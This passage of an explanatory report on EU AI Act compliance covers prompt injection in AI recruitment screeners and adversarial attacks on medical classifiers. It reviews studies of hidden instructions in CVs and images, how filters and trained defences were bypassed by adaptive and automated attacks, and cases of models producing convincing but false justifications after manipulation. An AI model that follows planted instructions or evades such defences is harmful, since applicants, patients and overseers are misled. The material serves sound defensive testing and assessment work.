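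The reasoning setting also affected how often attacks succeeded. With minimal reasoning, about 95% of attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded. With high reasoning, between 17% and 26% did, depending on where in the profile the planted text was placed. A provider that reduces reasoning to save money should therefore repeat its security tests.

Newer models resist simple planted commands better than older ones. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 trials in which models graded student essays and research papers. Planted instructions raised scores by an average of only 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. However, Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose by more than 10 points when a long instruction appeared at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper. Planted instructions raised the scores given by GPT-4o mini, an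 older and smaller model, by almost 20 points on average.

The study tested only plain demands for full marks, so its results do not show that the same models would resist a false notice about job requirements. The models mentioned the planted text in just 1.4% of trials, so a provider cannot rely on them to report attacks.

#### A persuasive wrong answer

A recruiter who reads the model's reasons may not notice the attack either. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) tested two versions of Qwen 3 30B on three invented applicants for a data science job. The least qualified had worked only as a supermarket cashier, and his CV contained a hidden command to recommend him.

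Both versions recommended him. The standard version wrote that he had experience with Python, which a recruiter could disprove by looking at the CV. The reasoning version's argument, that as a native German speaker he would fit in best at an office in Mannheim, was harder to check. When the hidden instructions became more complicated and absurd, the reasoning version revealed the manipulation by writing that it had "reframed" his basic skills.

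Wirth's case study doesn't show how often this happens, but it qualifies the finding by Mu and colleagues that more reasoning can help. Planted instructions may be less likely to work on a reasoning model, but when they do work, the model's output may be more convincing.

### Planted text in medicine

The tumour classifier in the earlier examples cannot follow written instructions, because it was trained only to classify scans. If the hospital replaces it with a vision-language model, which reads images and writes a report, any words in the image can act as part of the prompt.

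*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) describes tests of this weakness on four commercial models. The researchers placed instructions in medical images, some so small or faint that a person would easily overlook them. The planted text could make all four models miss a tumour. A digital signature from the scanner would expose words that an intruder added later, but not words that someone entered at the scanner before it signed the image.

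*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025) reports that planted instructions led commercial models to recommend unsafe treatments in simulated conversations with patients, including drugs that can seriously harm an unborn child. The patient is the victim here, unlike in recruitment, where the person who plants the text benefits from it. The patient may also have no second opinion to compare with the advice.

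Both studies were experiments, so they show what an attacker could do, not how often it happens in hospitals.

### Marking the text and warning the model

The simplest defence is to put the CV between boundary marks and instruct the model to treat everything inside them as material to assess. The software has to delete any copies of those marks from the CV first. Otherwise an applicant could insert a closing mark and make the text after it look as if it came from the employer.

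*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports that marking stopped every attack in a test with 104 invented documents. This is weak evidence, because the test used a simulated screener instead of a language model. The simulator looks for commands only outside the marked block and the employer's instructions, so it could not have followed a command inside the block. The test shows that the software assembles the prompt correctly, but not that a real model would ignore commands inside the marked block.

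Mu and colleagues tested a related defence on real models, adding one line that told the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat. When the attack text was planted at the end of a profile, this line cut the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 2.1% on GPT-4o mini, but only from 53.8% to 51.2% on Qwen3 8B without reasoning. A provider therefore cannot assume that a warning that protects one model will protect another.

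Overall, the warning lowered attack success by 10.1 percentage points and increased false rejections by 12.5%. Suppose 1,000 people apply, ten of them hide text, and 400 of the honest applicants are suitable. If the increase in false rejections is also in percentage points, the warning stops about one attack and wrongly rejects about 50 more suitable people. Telling the model to ignore planted text, without penalising the applicant for it, might lead to fewer false rejections, but the provider would have to test that.

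### Training the model to rank instructions

A developer can train a model to give the system's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over any in a document. In a stricter version, called "structured queries", the developer sets off trusted instructions with reserved marks and trains the model to follow only those instructions.

Barach considers this kind of training the best evidence that separating instructions from data can work. But it requires access to the model's parameters or training process. A company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks that access, so it has to choose a model whose developer has already trained it this way.

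Mu and colleagues inserted an unrelated instruction at a random point in each of 10,000 general conversations and trained a model to point it out. The method needs no CVs, which is useful because examples of real attacks are scarce. It lowered attack success by 15.4 percentage points and increased false rejections by 10.4%, doing better than the warning on both measures. Together, the two defences lowered attack success by 26.3 points.

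The training has two drawbacks for recruitment. The model learns to report the inserted instruction and ask what to do instead of finishing the task, so a person has to take over. It also learns to recognise instructions, so it may miss hidden text that only makes a claim, such as that the applicant worked as an engineer for five years.

### Filters

A filter searches the CV for planted text before the model reads it. Zhang and colleagues tested three general filters on 10,000 real CVs, 100 of which contained hidden manipulation. The table shows their results converted into numbers of CVs.

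| Filter | Manipulated CVs found, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | About 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5 | About 6 |
| DataSentinel | 87 | More than 9,000 |

PromptArmor and PromptGuard mainly look for commands, but a hidden list of skills reads like any other part of a CV. DataSentinel finds most of the manipulated CVs only because it flags nearly all CVs.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by looking for text that people cannot see. The detector they used to count manipulated CVs takes 1.35 seconds and costs a hundredth of a US cent per CV, and about 86% of its flags are correct. Their other detector compares an image of each page with the extracted text. About 93% of its flags are correct, but it takes almost 25 seconds per CV and costs 134 times as much.

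The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general filters, because both of the researchers' own detectors had already flagged all 100 manipulated CVs in the test. The test therefore could not show what those detectors miss. The language model that the first detector uses to judge hidden text might also follow an instruction in that text.

An applicant could also get past the filter by adding pages to a CV. Both detectors produced a valid result for only 62,029 of 83,277 CVs, mainly because the image comparison timed out on unusually long ones. The provider should hold back a CV whose check did not finish, or compare it page by page, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

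#### What to do with a flagged CV

Automatically rejecting applications that contain hidden text would be unfair because, as Duke University points out, some applicants may have used a template without knowing the text was there. The software can instead delete the hidden text and rank the application on what remains, so an honest applicant loses almost nothing that a recruiter would have seen.

A stricter option is to give the model only text recognised from an image of the page. The main drawback is recognition errors, especially with unusual fonts and layouts, so the provider should compare the rankings of honest CVs with and without this step.

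Barach found that all the planted text that escaped the ResumeShield filters was visible on the page. The test was small and artificial, but in real hiring too, if the software reads only what people can see, an applicant who plants a command has to risk a recruiter reading it. That risk deters cheating only if a recruiter opens the CV.

### Limiting what the system can do

The provider can prevent some of the damage even if the model follows an applicant's planted instructions. Recruitment software does not need to send emails, change records or open other applicants' files, so the provider should not give the model those powers. The limits have to be in ordinary code outside the model, because planted text could override a limit that exists only in the model's prompt.

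*Regulating AI Agents* describes how an AI agent running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Payment software that enforced a minimum price would have prevented much of this, however persuasive the customers were.

The provider can also have the model score each CV separately, so that a command to make rival applicants look bad, such as the one in Wirth's experiment, cannot affect other CVs. However, the model can then no longer compare applicants directly, and its standards may vary slightly from one CV to the next. Separate scoring also does not stop applicants from raising their own scores, the effect Mu and colleagues measured.

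Human review works better if recruiters see the visible CV and the passages a score is based on, not just the model's argument. Baxi and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny near the shortlist cut-off, where a small gain in rank can change the outcome.

### Keeping the CV away from the decision

A stronger design divides the work so that the part that reads untrusted text cannot decide what happens next. CaMeL, which researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two language models and a program that supervises them:

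1. One model sees only the trusted request and writes a plan in the form of computer code.
2. The other model reads the untrusted documents and extracts the information the plan needs, but cannot take any action.
3. The program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks any use that the rules forbid.

A planted instruction therefore cannot add a step to the plan. The design works with existing models without retraining, but it completes somewhat fewer tasks than an unprotected system because some tasks require the plan to change after the model has read a document.

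In recruitment, a provider could use a model to fill in a fixed form from each CV, with fields for years of experience, degrees and skills. Ordinary code would then compare the form with the job's requirements. The form would have no field for a command to recommend the applicant. The false notice about relaxed requirements, which was the most effective attack on Qwen3 8B, should also fail because the code takes the requirements from the employer's records.

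This does not stop an applicant from changing the facts the model records. Planted text might make the model enter ten years of experience instead of five, and the code would then correctly calculate a score from the wrong number. The provider can reduce this risk by requiring the model to copy the passage that supports each entry and having the code check that the passage appears on the visible page. A false claim in the visible text would still pass, but it would also deceive a human reader.

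The form can itself reduce accuracy, because a career break or an unusual qualification may matter to a recruiter but not fit any field. The provider should therefore test the design on unconventional CVs from suitable applicants, as well as on attacks.

### Can prompt injection be fixed?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. Developers can prevent SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases, by keeping commands and data apart. Current language models do not enforce this boundary inside a prompt, so the Centre advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not to use a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

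Barach cites work that tries to build the missing boundary by labelling text as trusted or untrusted in the model's internal representation, where an applicant cannot forge the label. This answers part of the Centre's objection. But the model still has to learn what to do with the label, so a good test result is evidence that the defence works but does not guarantee it.

Barach also argues that the surrounding system can impose the boundary, whatever the model does. CaMeL supports that argument for actions, because if the code never lets the reading model send an email, no wording in a document can make it send one. The argument is much less convincing for judgements. A CV's score has to depend on what the CV contains, so no design can stop the applicant's text from affecting the result.

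A recruitment system is therefore harder to protect than an assistant that books meetings. The provider can design the system to rule out some consequences, but it can only reduce the risk that planted instructions change the ranking, and measure the risk that remains. Its tests must include attacks by people who know the defences, because a defence that stops familiar attacks may fail against new ones.

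The law does not demand a complete fix, but CEN-CENELEC expect providers to take foreseeable misuse into account. A provider that knows about hidden text can hardly call it unforeseeable, whether or not an applicant counts as an "unauthorised third party".

### When another company supplies the model

Many recruitment companies build their software on a language model from a larger developer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* explains that the recruitment company is then the provider of the high-risk system and must ensure that the whole system complies. The company cannot pass this responsibility to the developer, even though it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

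Article 25(4) of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires the provider and its supplier to have a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. What the supplier must offer is based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

The Act does not list what such an agreement should contain on prompt injection. The evidence above suggests five items:

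- the exact version and settings of the model, with notice before either changes, because vulnerability varies so much between them
- the supplier's own attack success rates, with the kinds of attack, the number of attempts allowed and the definition of success
- an explanation of which parts of a prompt the model treats as trusted
- permission to run attack tests, so that the supplier does not block the provider's account for sending malicious text
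- a contact and a deadline for dealing with newly discovered attacks.

In recruitment, an attack's success rate on a single attempt may understate the risk. An applicant can usually submit only one CV per vacancy, but may be able to repeatedly test planted instructions on the same public model beforehand.

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose AI models. A company that builds recruitment software on an open language model therefore still needs an agreement with the model's developer. It is unclear how this will work when thousands of companies download a model without contacting the developer. The licence and published documentation might serve as a starting point.

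#### Turning a general tool into a high-risk system

An employer can become a provider by changing the purpose of someone else's system, for example by using a general office assistant to rank applicants. Article 25(2) then requires the original provider to cooperate by supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing.

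The original provider avoids these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores this notice takes on all the duties of a provider, with no right to help under that paragraph. Employers should therefore read the terms of use before entering any CVs.

A written agreement does not guarantee that the provider will get good enough information. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents widen the existing gaps in knowledge between the model's developer, the system's provider and the deployer. An agent may read many documents and use several tools before it produces a result, so none of the three may be able to see the whole path from a planted sentence to its effect. The provider is in the best position to record that path because it decides which documents and tools the model can reach. If the developer will not give the provider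 what it needs to test the system properly, the provider has to choose another model or reduce what the system does.

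## Testing the defences and deciding whether they suffice

A test can show that particular attacks fail against a defence, but not that every attack would. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests. A provider therefore needs evidence of how hard its testers tried, as well as a low attack success rate.

### The order of work

The table sets out the work for altered scans, with the matching headings from clause 11 of the draft standard prEN 18282.

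| Step | For the tumour software | Heading in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the attacker and the pass mark | An intruder with a copy of the model may change each pixel by up to eight brightness levels, and the software must still find a stated share of the tumours | Attacker knowledge assumptions; acceptance criteria |
| 2. Choose the attacks | Faint noise computed on the model itself or on a similar one | Identification of relevant adversarial attacks |
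| 3. Run standard attacks | Published attack programs, unchanged | Test design and execution |
| 4. Run adaptive attacks | Attacks designed to get past this software's own detector | Test design and execution |
| 5. Red-team the whole system | People look for any way in, from the scanner to the radiologist's screen | Composite and red-team testing |
| 6. Compare the results with the pass mark | Sensitivity on altered scans | Acceptance criteria |
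| 7. Repeat after changes | A new model, detector or type of scanner | Life cycle triggers |

CEN-CENELEC also list separate tests for poisoning, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model or algorithm, which can follow the same steps. To test resistance to poisoning, for example, the provider can plant a known number of poisoned scans in a copy of its training data. It then checks how many its screening finds, and whether a model trained on the remaining data responds to the trigger.

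Testing starts with standard attacks because they take few resources to run, and a defence that fails them needs no further testing until someone improves it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a workable definition of adaptive attacks on AI agents that browse the web. The adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules and sees how it responds, but has no access to its parameters. An attack succeeds only if it evades the defence and gets the agent to take the action the attacker wanted.

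In recruitment, this means that the testers know how the software removes hidden text. They succeed when a CV gets past that step and gets an unsuitable applicant shortlisted.

If the testers find a weakness and the provider fixes it, the next test needs new attacks designed against the fix. Rerunning the old ones would show only that the provider has blocked the attacks it already knew about.

#### What ISO/IEC 24029 adds

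The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, an overview of existing methods, became a European document in December 2023 as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) covers formal methods, which analyse the model mathematically and end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A proof covers every change within the stated limits, including those no tester thought of, but the methods can be hard to apply to large models.

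Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. ISO/IEC's vote on it closed in April 2026. The draft requires the provider to set a threshold before the assessment and justify it. For attacks, ISO/IEC suggest measuring how often the model misclassifies inputs when an attacker can change them by up to a fixed amount. Their example attacks are the fast gradient sign method and its multi-step successor, projected gradient descent.

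The draft does not mention adaptive attacks, so a provider could follow it closely and still test only with methods that are about ten years old. It also treats resistance to attack as a kind of robustness, but the test results belong under the cybersecurity duty in Article 15(5). Its triggers for retesting include a change in numerical precision when the provider adapts the model to particular hardware, which is easy to overlook.

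### Why weak tests flatter a defence

A test tries only some of the attacks the stated attacker could make, so, apart from sampling error, the measured accuracy under attack can be too high but not too low.

A provider can add to the error by reporting the results of each attack separately. For example, suppose the software classifies 200 scans correctly without an attack. One attack makes it misclassify 40 of them and another makes it misclassify 50, with 20 scans in both groups. Its accuracy is 80% under the first attack and 75% under the second. But a real attacker can use whichever attack works on a given scan, which makes the software misclassify 70 scans and lowers its accuracy to 65%.

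A defence can also make the test attack fail without making the model safer. The four-pixel classifier in the section on manipulated inputs gave a score of 0.35, or "suspicious", and an attacker lowered it to −0.05 by moving each pixel by 0.05. If the developer then adds a step that rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.05, an attacker who brightens a pixel by 0.01 sees no change in the score, because the rounding removes the difference. The gradient is zero, so an attack that follows it finds nothing and the classifier looks secure.

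The original alteration still works because rounding does not remove a change of exactly 0.05. The attacker can find this alteration just by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding step.

### Three rounds of retesting

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem in seven of nine defences from one leading conference whose developers claimed they withstood attackers with full knowledge. The seven relied on gradients that were missing, random, or too large or small to use. The researchers broke six of them completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits each developer had set. Tested on their own, the six were at most 9% accurate under attack.

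The attacks sometimes succeeded against Madry and colleagues' form of adversarial training, but no more often than its developers had reported.

By 2020, nearly all developers had responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got around all 13 defences they selected, and reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended model. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. An assessor who reads that a provider "ran adaptive attacks" should therefore ask what the testers adapted and why.

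#### Language models in 2025

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop planted instructions and others to stop users from getting harmful answers. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the retests the rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

The results weaken the case for several defences that a recruitment company might choose. The researchers' attacks succeeded every time against structured queries, a defence that trains a model to follow only trusted instructions. They succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model also trained to resist planted instructions, up from a reported 2%. PromptGuard, a filter that also missed most of the hidden text in real CVs, let through more than 90% of the attacks.

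An automated search succeeded against one detector 76% of the time without information about how the detector worked, and 95% of the time with full details.

These figures are not estimates of how often a job applicant would succeed. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take, so they chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Effort matters to a provider, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experts and attack programs can still consistently get around the safeguards of the most advanced models, but that developers have greatly increased the work this takes. A test report should therefore state how much time and money each successful attack took, and how many attempts.

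### When AI systems search for the attacks

Adaptive attacks can now be automated in some cases, although Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate them. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents more than 30 published attack methods for language models and a program that scored new ones. The agents proposed a method, ran it, read the result and tried again, typically about 100 times, with no person involved.

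The best new method got 80% of a set of dangerous requests past a safety filter from OpenAI, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. Another, which the agents had developed on smaller, unrelated models, succeeded in all 50 tests against a large version of Meta SecAlign, where earlier automated methods reached 82%. Both evaluations assumed full access to the target model, so the results apply more to recruitment software built on an openly available model than to software whose model is rented over the internet.

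The agents mostly recombined known ideas, and they did much worse when they started with only one published method. A provider that uses such a search should therefore give the agents the published attacks and a full description of the defence.

#### What this does to the cost of testing

Automated tests can be quite cheap. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems that review software changes. The whole study, with 159 test cases and five defences, cost $4,277, or about $27 per case.

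It also measured how much an attacker gains from feedback. When the reviewing system gave full explanations, 33 attacks succeeded, compared with 19 when it gave only its verdict. Recruitment software that explains its rankings to applicants would also help an attacker, so testers should receive the same explanations as applicants.

Attackers can also use more efficient searches. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent found attack strategies that worked across five families of models. The paper recommends planning for attackers who can change their whole method, not only the wording of a prompt. An attack budget that was realistic when the provider wrote its risk assessment may be too low a year later.

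*Claudini* proposes automated search as the minimum for evaluating any defence. That is reasonable for language models, but a provider should do more. In *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises but only 37% of real ones, so an agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works.

People also found attacks that programs missed. On a selection of the 2025 tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human testers succeeded in all of them. The comparison was uneven because the human competition had more than 500 participants, but it shows why the fifth step needs people.

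### Signs of a bad test

Some test results show that the attack is not working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five, and the first two entries below draw on them.

- **Success does not rise with the attacker's effort.** If an attack fools the software on 12% of scans when it may change each pixel by eight levels, and still on 12% when it may change them by 32, the search is probably stuck. With no limit at all, success should reach 100%, because the attacker can replace the whole scan.
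- **Query-only attacks beat full-knowledge ones.** An attacker with a copy of the model can do everything that an outsider can, and more. If the outsider's attack works on 30% of scans and the insider's on 10%, the insider's attack is faulty.
- **The testers ran only old attacks.** *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a filter called PIGuard stopped every attack from a fixed set, on every model tested. Against most defences that did well on the fixed set, automated adaptive attacks again succeeded at rates too high to ignore.

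Other signs are that a one-step attack does better than a many-step one, and that random changes fool the model where a gradient-based search failed.

The second sign is less reliable for language models. Gradient-based search still works unreliably on text, so a query-only attack may do better even if the defence hides nothing. The provider should therefore run both kinds of attack and count a case as lost if either succeeds. It should do the same with old, fixed attacks and new, adaptive ones, because the fixed attacks did better in a few of *AutoDojo*'s tests.

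*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that checks for hidden gradients, and for gaps between full-knowledge and query-only results, before the main test. A clean result from such checks proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that developers had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, although some defences hide their gradients without showing these signs.

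The scoring can also be wrong. Many tests of language models use another model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and an attack can also cause that model to err. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, and a provider should do the same for at least a sample of successes and failures.

### How many attempts are enough?

If no attack succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the true success rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound *u* is the rate at which a run of *n* failures would happen only 5% of the time:

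(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%. That sounds low, but an attacker may try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 63%. A system that passed all 300 tests could therefore still be one that an attacker would probably defeat within 100 attempts.

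| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

A few successful attacks raise the upper bound considerably. Three successes in 300 attempts give a measured rate of 1%, but a 95% upper bound of about 2.6%.

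#### Independent attempts

The formula applies only to independent attempts. Suppose the testers write ten different planted instructions and make 30 small variations of each. If the variations of an instruction all succeed or fail together, the test contains ten independent attempts, not 300, and the upper bound is 26%.

The provider also has to decide whether an attempt is a single message or a series of messages. In Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries*, AI attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time with their first message, but 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when they had 15 rounds and could learn from the answers. Repetition alone may explain much of the increase, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time.

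Applicants can practise on a public model before submitting a CV, so the test should let testers practise as much as an applicant could and count each finished CV as one attempt.

Small samples make comparisons between models unreliable. In one scenario of the same study, attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 36% to 80%) and 7% of the time on GPT-5.4 (1% to 30%). The difference is clear, but neither rate is precise enough to put in a risk assessment. Over all 21 scenarios, the two models did about equally well. A company choosing between them should test them on its own task instead of relying on the average.

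The upper bound also applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Three thousand failed attempts with old attacks are almost no evidence of how the system would withstand a new one. After a few hundred attempts, the provider may therefore learn more by hiring better attackers than by repeating the same attacks.

### What "appropriate" can mean as a pass mark

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the intended purpose. To decide what level is "appropriate" under Article 15, a provider can judge its system against the state of the art, the harm at stake or the performance of a person doing the same task.

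#### The state of the art

This comparison shows whether the provider could reasonably have done better. It works best for image classifiers, which can be tested with AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks. *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* (2026) notes that no equivalent yet exists for testing whether users can get around a language model's safety rules, so published rates for different language models are often not comparable.

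A comparison of defences is fair only if each one faces attacks designed for it. *RATION* (2026), which presents a way to control what AI agents may do, allowed attackers up to 200 runs per task against its own defence. It tested rival defences only against ready-made attacks, so, as the paper acknowledges, its figures may make them look safer than they are.

Even the best available defence can be too weak. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews defences against adversarial examples and finds none that satisfactorily combines guarantees, practical robustness and large-scale use. Matching competitors' defences shows reasonable effort, but a hospital cannot conclude from this that the remaining risk is acceptable.

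#### The harm at stake

Here the provider sets the pass mark according to the damage it can accept. In the earlier example, an attacker altered 200 scans with tumours, and the software would have found 180 of them without the attack. If the provider and the hospital decide that such an attack may cause at most 40 extra missed tumours, the software has to find at least 140 of the 200, a sensitivity of 70% on altered scans.

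Recruitment software that handles 100,000 CVs a year would receive about 70 with explicit planted instructions, according to the earlier estimate. If 10% of these attacks succeeded, about seven applicants a year would gain an undeserved advantage, compared with fewer than one if 1% succeeded. The estimate of 70 could soon be out of date, because more applicants will plant instructions if word spreads that the method works on a particular product.

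#### A person doing the task

A recruiter reading the page can't see white text on a white background, so by this standard hidden text should not affect the software either. An invented degree in visible text can deceive both, and the software need not do better than the recruiter. The comparison also helps with scans, where a radiologist would usually still see a tumour under faint noise.

Software that is fooled as often as a single recruiter could do more damage, because a trick that works on one copy of a program works on every copy. People also have weaknesses, such as fatigue, but they do not all make the same mistake.

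#### Combining the three

Harm is the best basis for the pass mark, because the Act is meant to protect people from it. Comparison with the state of the art can then show whether a stronger defence was available, and comparison with human performance can show whether the task should be automated at all. If no available defence reaches the pass mark, the provider should narrow the system's purpose or keep it off the market. Lowering the mark after seeing the results would defeat the point of setting it beforehand.

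The provider also needs to set a minimum standard for performance in ordinary use, since a filter that rejects every CV would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring four things together: successful attacks, how useful the system remains compared with an undefended one, how often it requests human approval, and how much extra computation it needs.

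CaMeL, the design that keeps untrusted text away from decisions, was the most effective defence overall in *AutoDojo*'s tests. It also reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models.

### Putting the evidence into an assurance case

An assurance case consists of a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. A recruitment company might claim:

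*An applicant who knows how the software works, and may rehearse on the same language model, reaches the shortlist through hidden text in at most 1% of attempts.*

The argument breaks this claim into steps that an assessor can check one by one.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The testers were at least as strong as a real applicant | A description of their knowledge, access, budget and rehearsals |
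| They tried to beat this particular defence | A log of every attack, including failures, and of how the testers adapted each one |
| The success rate is at most 1% | No success in 300 independent attempts, with results checked by a person |
| The company tested the product it sells | Version numbers and hashes for the model, prompt and filters |
| The defence does not harm honest applicants | Rankings of the same honest CVs with and without the defence |

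The assessor should look for ways a step could be false. For example, the 300 CVs might all be for IT jobs, while the company also sells the software to hospitals. The claim also doesn't cover instructions planted in visible text, so the company needs a separate claim for those.

Some evidence should lead an assessor to reject the case or send it back:

- a claim that the system is "robust to attacks", with no attacker and no limits
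- results on random noise offered as proof of resistance to deliberate changes
- a pass mark that the provider wrote after it had the results
- an "adaptive" test with no record of what the testers changed for this defence
- test results for an earlier version, with no reason why they still apply
- a supplier's figures for the language model alone, offered as evidence for the whole product
- the absence of known incidents, offered as proof of security.

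*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* checks resistance to attacks by asking whether the provider carries out adversarial testing. Nearly all the developers whose defences failed in 2020 could have answered yes. A better question is what the strongest attack was and why the provider believes a stronger one would be hard to find.

A record of successful attacks should not count against a provider that fixed the weaknesses and tested again. It shows that the testers could find weaknesses, whereas a log with no successes could mean either a strong defence or weak testers. One way to check which is to have the same testers attack a version without the defence. If they cannot break that version either, their failure against the defended one is only weak evidence that the defence works.

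A recruitment company that assesses its own system also needs testers from outside the development team. The developers of a defence should try to break it first, because they are often well placed to find its flaws. The company should then give the defence, with full documentation, to the outside testers.

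## Declaring accuracy and keeping it up after release

A hospital that buys the tumour software will probably never see the provider's test logs, so it relies on the instructions for use. The provider should use them to state how well the software works, how far an attacker can reduce its performance and what it did not test. After the sale, the provider has to find out whether those figures are still correct.

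### What the provider has to write down

Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the robustness and cybersecurity that a deployer can expect, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. For the tumour software, these circumstances could include a new type of scanner, stronger image compression or an unsigned connection between the scanner and the software. For recruitment software, they could include scanned paper CVs or languages the provider did not test.

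The Annex IV technical documentation is for authorities and notified bodies. It must contain the test methods, signed and dated test reports, the reasons for choosing the metrics, the cybersecurity measures and the plan for monitoring the system after release. The CEN-CENELEC draft has separate headings for documenting circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and instructions for use. A provider could use these headings to organise the security part of the file.

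The declared figures also affect what later counts as a malfunction. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a system malfunctions if it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. If a provider declares a figure from an unusually easy test, its system is therefore more likely to malfunction in this sense once it is in use. The provider could reduce this risk by declaring a very low figure, but an authority might then question whether that level is "appropriate" under Article 15(1).

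### A model declaration

Here is what a declaration for the tumour software might look like, with invented figures.

| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Version | 4.2, with hashes of the model and its settings |
| Clean accuracy | 94.5% on 10,000 scans from four hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Tumours found (sensitivity) | 900 of 1,000, or 90% (95% confidence interval 88% to 92%) |
| Healthy scans cleared (specificity) | 8,550 of 9,000, or 95% (94.5% to 95.4%) |
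| Stated attacker | Has a copy of the model, knows its defences and may change each pixel by up to eight of 256 brightness levels |
| Accuracy under attack | 79.5% on 400 altered scans, half of them with tumours |
| Sensitivity under attack | 156 of 200, or 78% (72% to 83%) |
| Specificity under attack | 162 of 200, or 81% (75% to 86%) |
| Circumstances that lower these figures | Scanners other than the three listed models, heavily compressed images, very small tumours |
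| Not tested | Larger or natural-looking alterations, another patient's scan in place of the original, an intruder who controls the scanner |
| What the hospital must do | Keep signature checks switched on, have a radiologist read every scan, report unexplained changes |
| Valid until | Any change to the model, its settings or the supported scanners |

The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because half of the altered scans show tumours but only a tenth of the unaltered ones do. If a tenth of the altered scans also showed tumours, accuracy under attack would be 80.7%. The provider should also state that it counted a scan as an error if any attack on it succeeded.

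A declaration for recruitment software could likewise give the share of suitable applicants who reach the shortlist, the success rate of hidden-text attacks, the number of attempts, and the kinds of planted text that the provider did not try.

#### Do these figures help attackers?

An attacker could use the "not tested" row to choose which attacks to try. The risk is greater for recruitment software than for the tumour software, because Annex VIII of the Act requires providers of most Annex III systems to put their instructions for use in a public EU database, where a job applicant could read them.

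Secrecy gives little protection, though information helps attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search against one detector, and it usually succeeded even without details of how the detector worked. A hospital that does not know how the software performs on altered scans also has no reason to spend money on protecting its scans.

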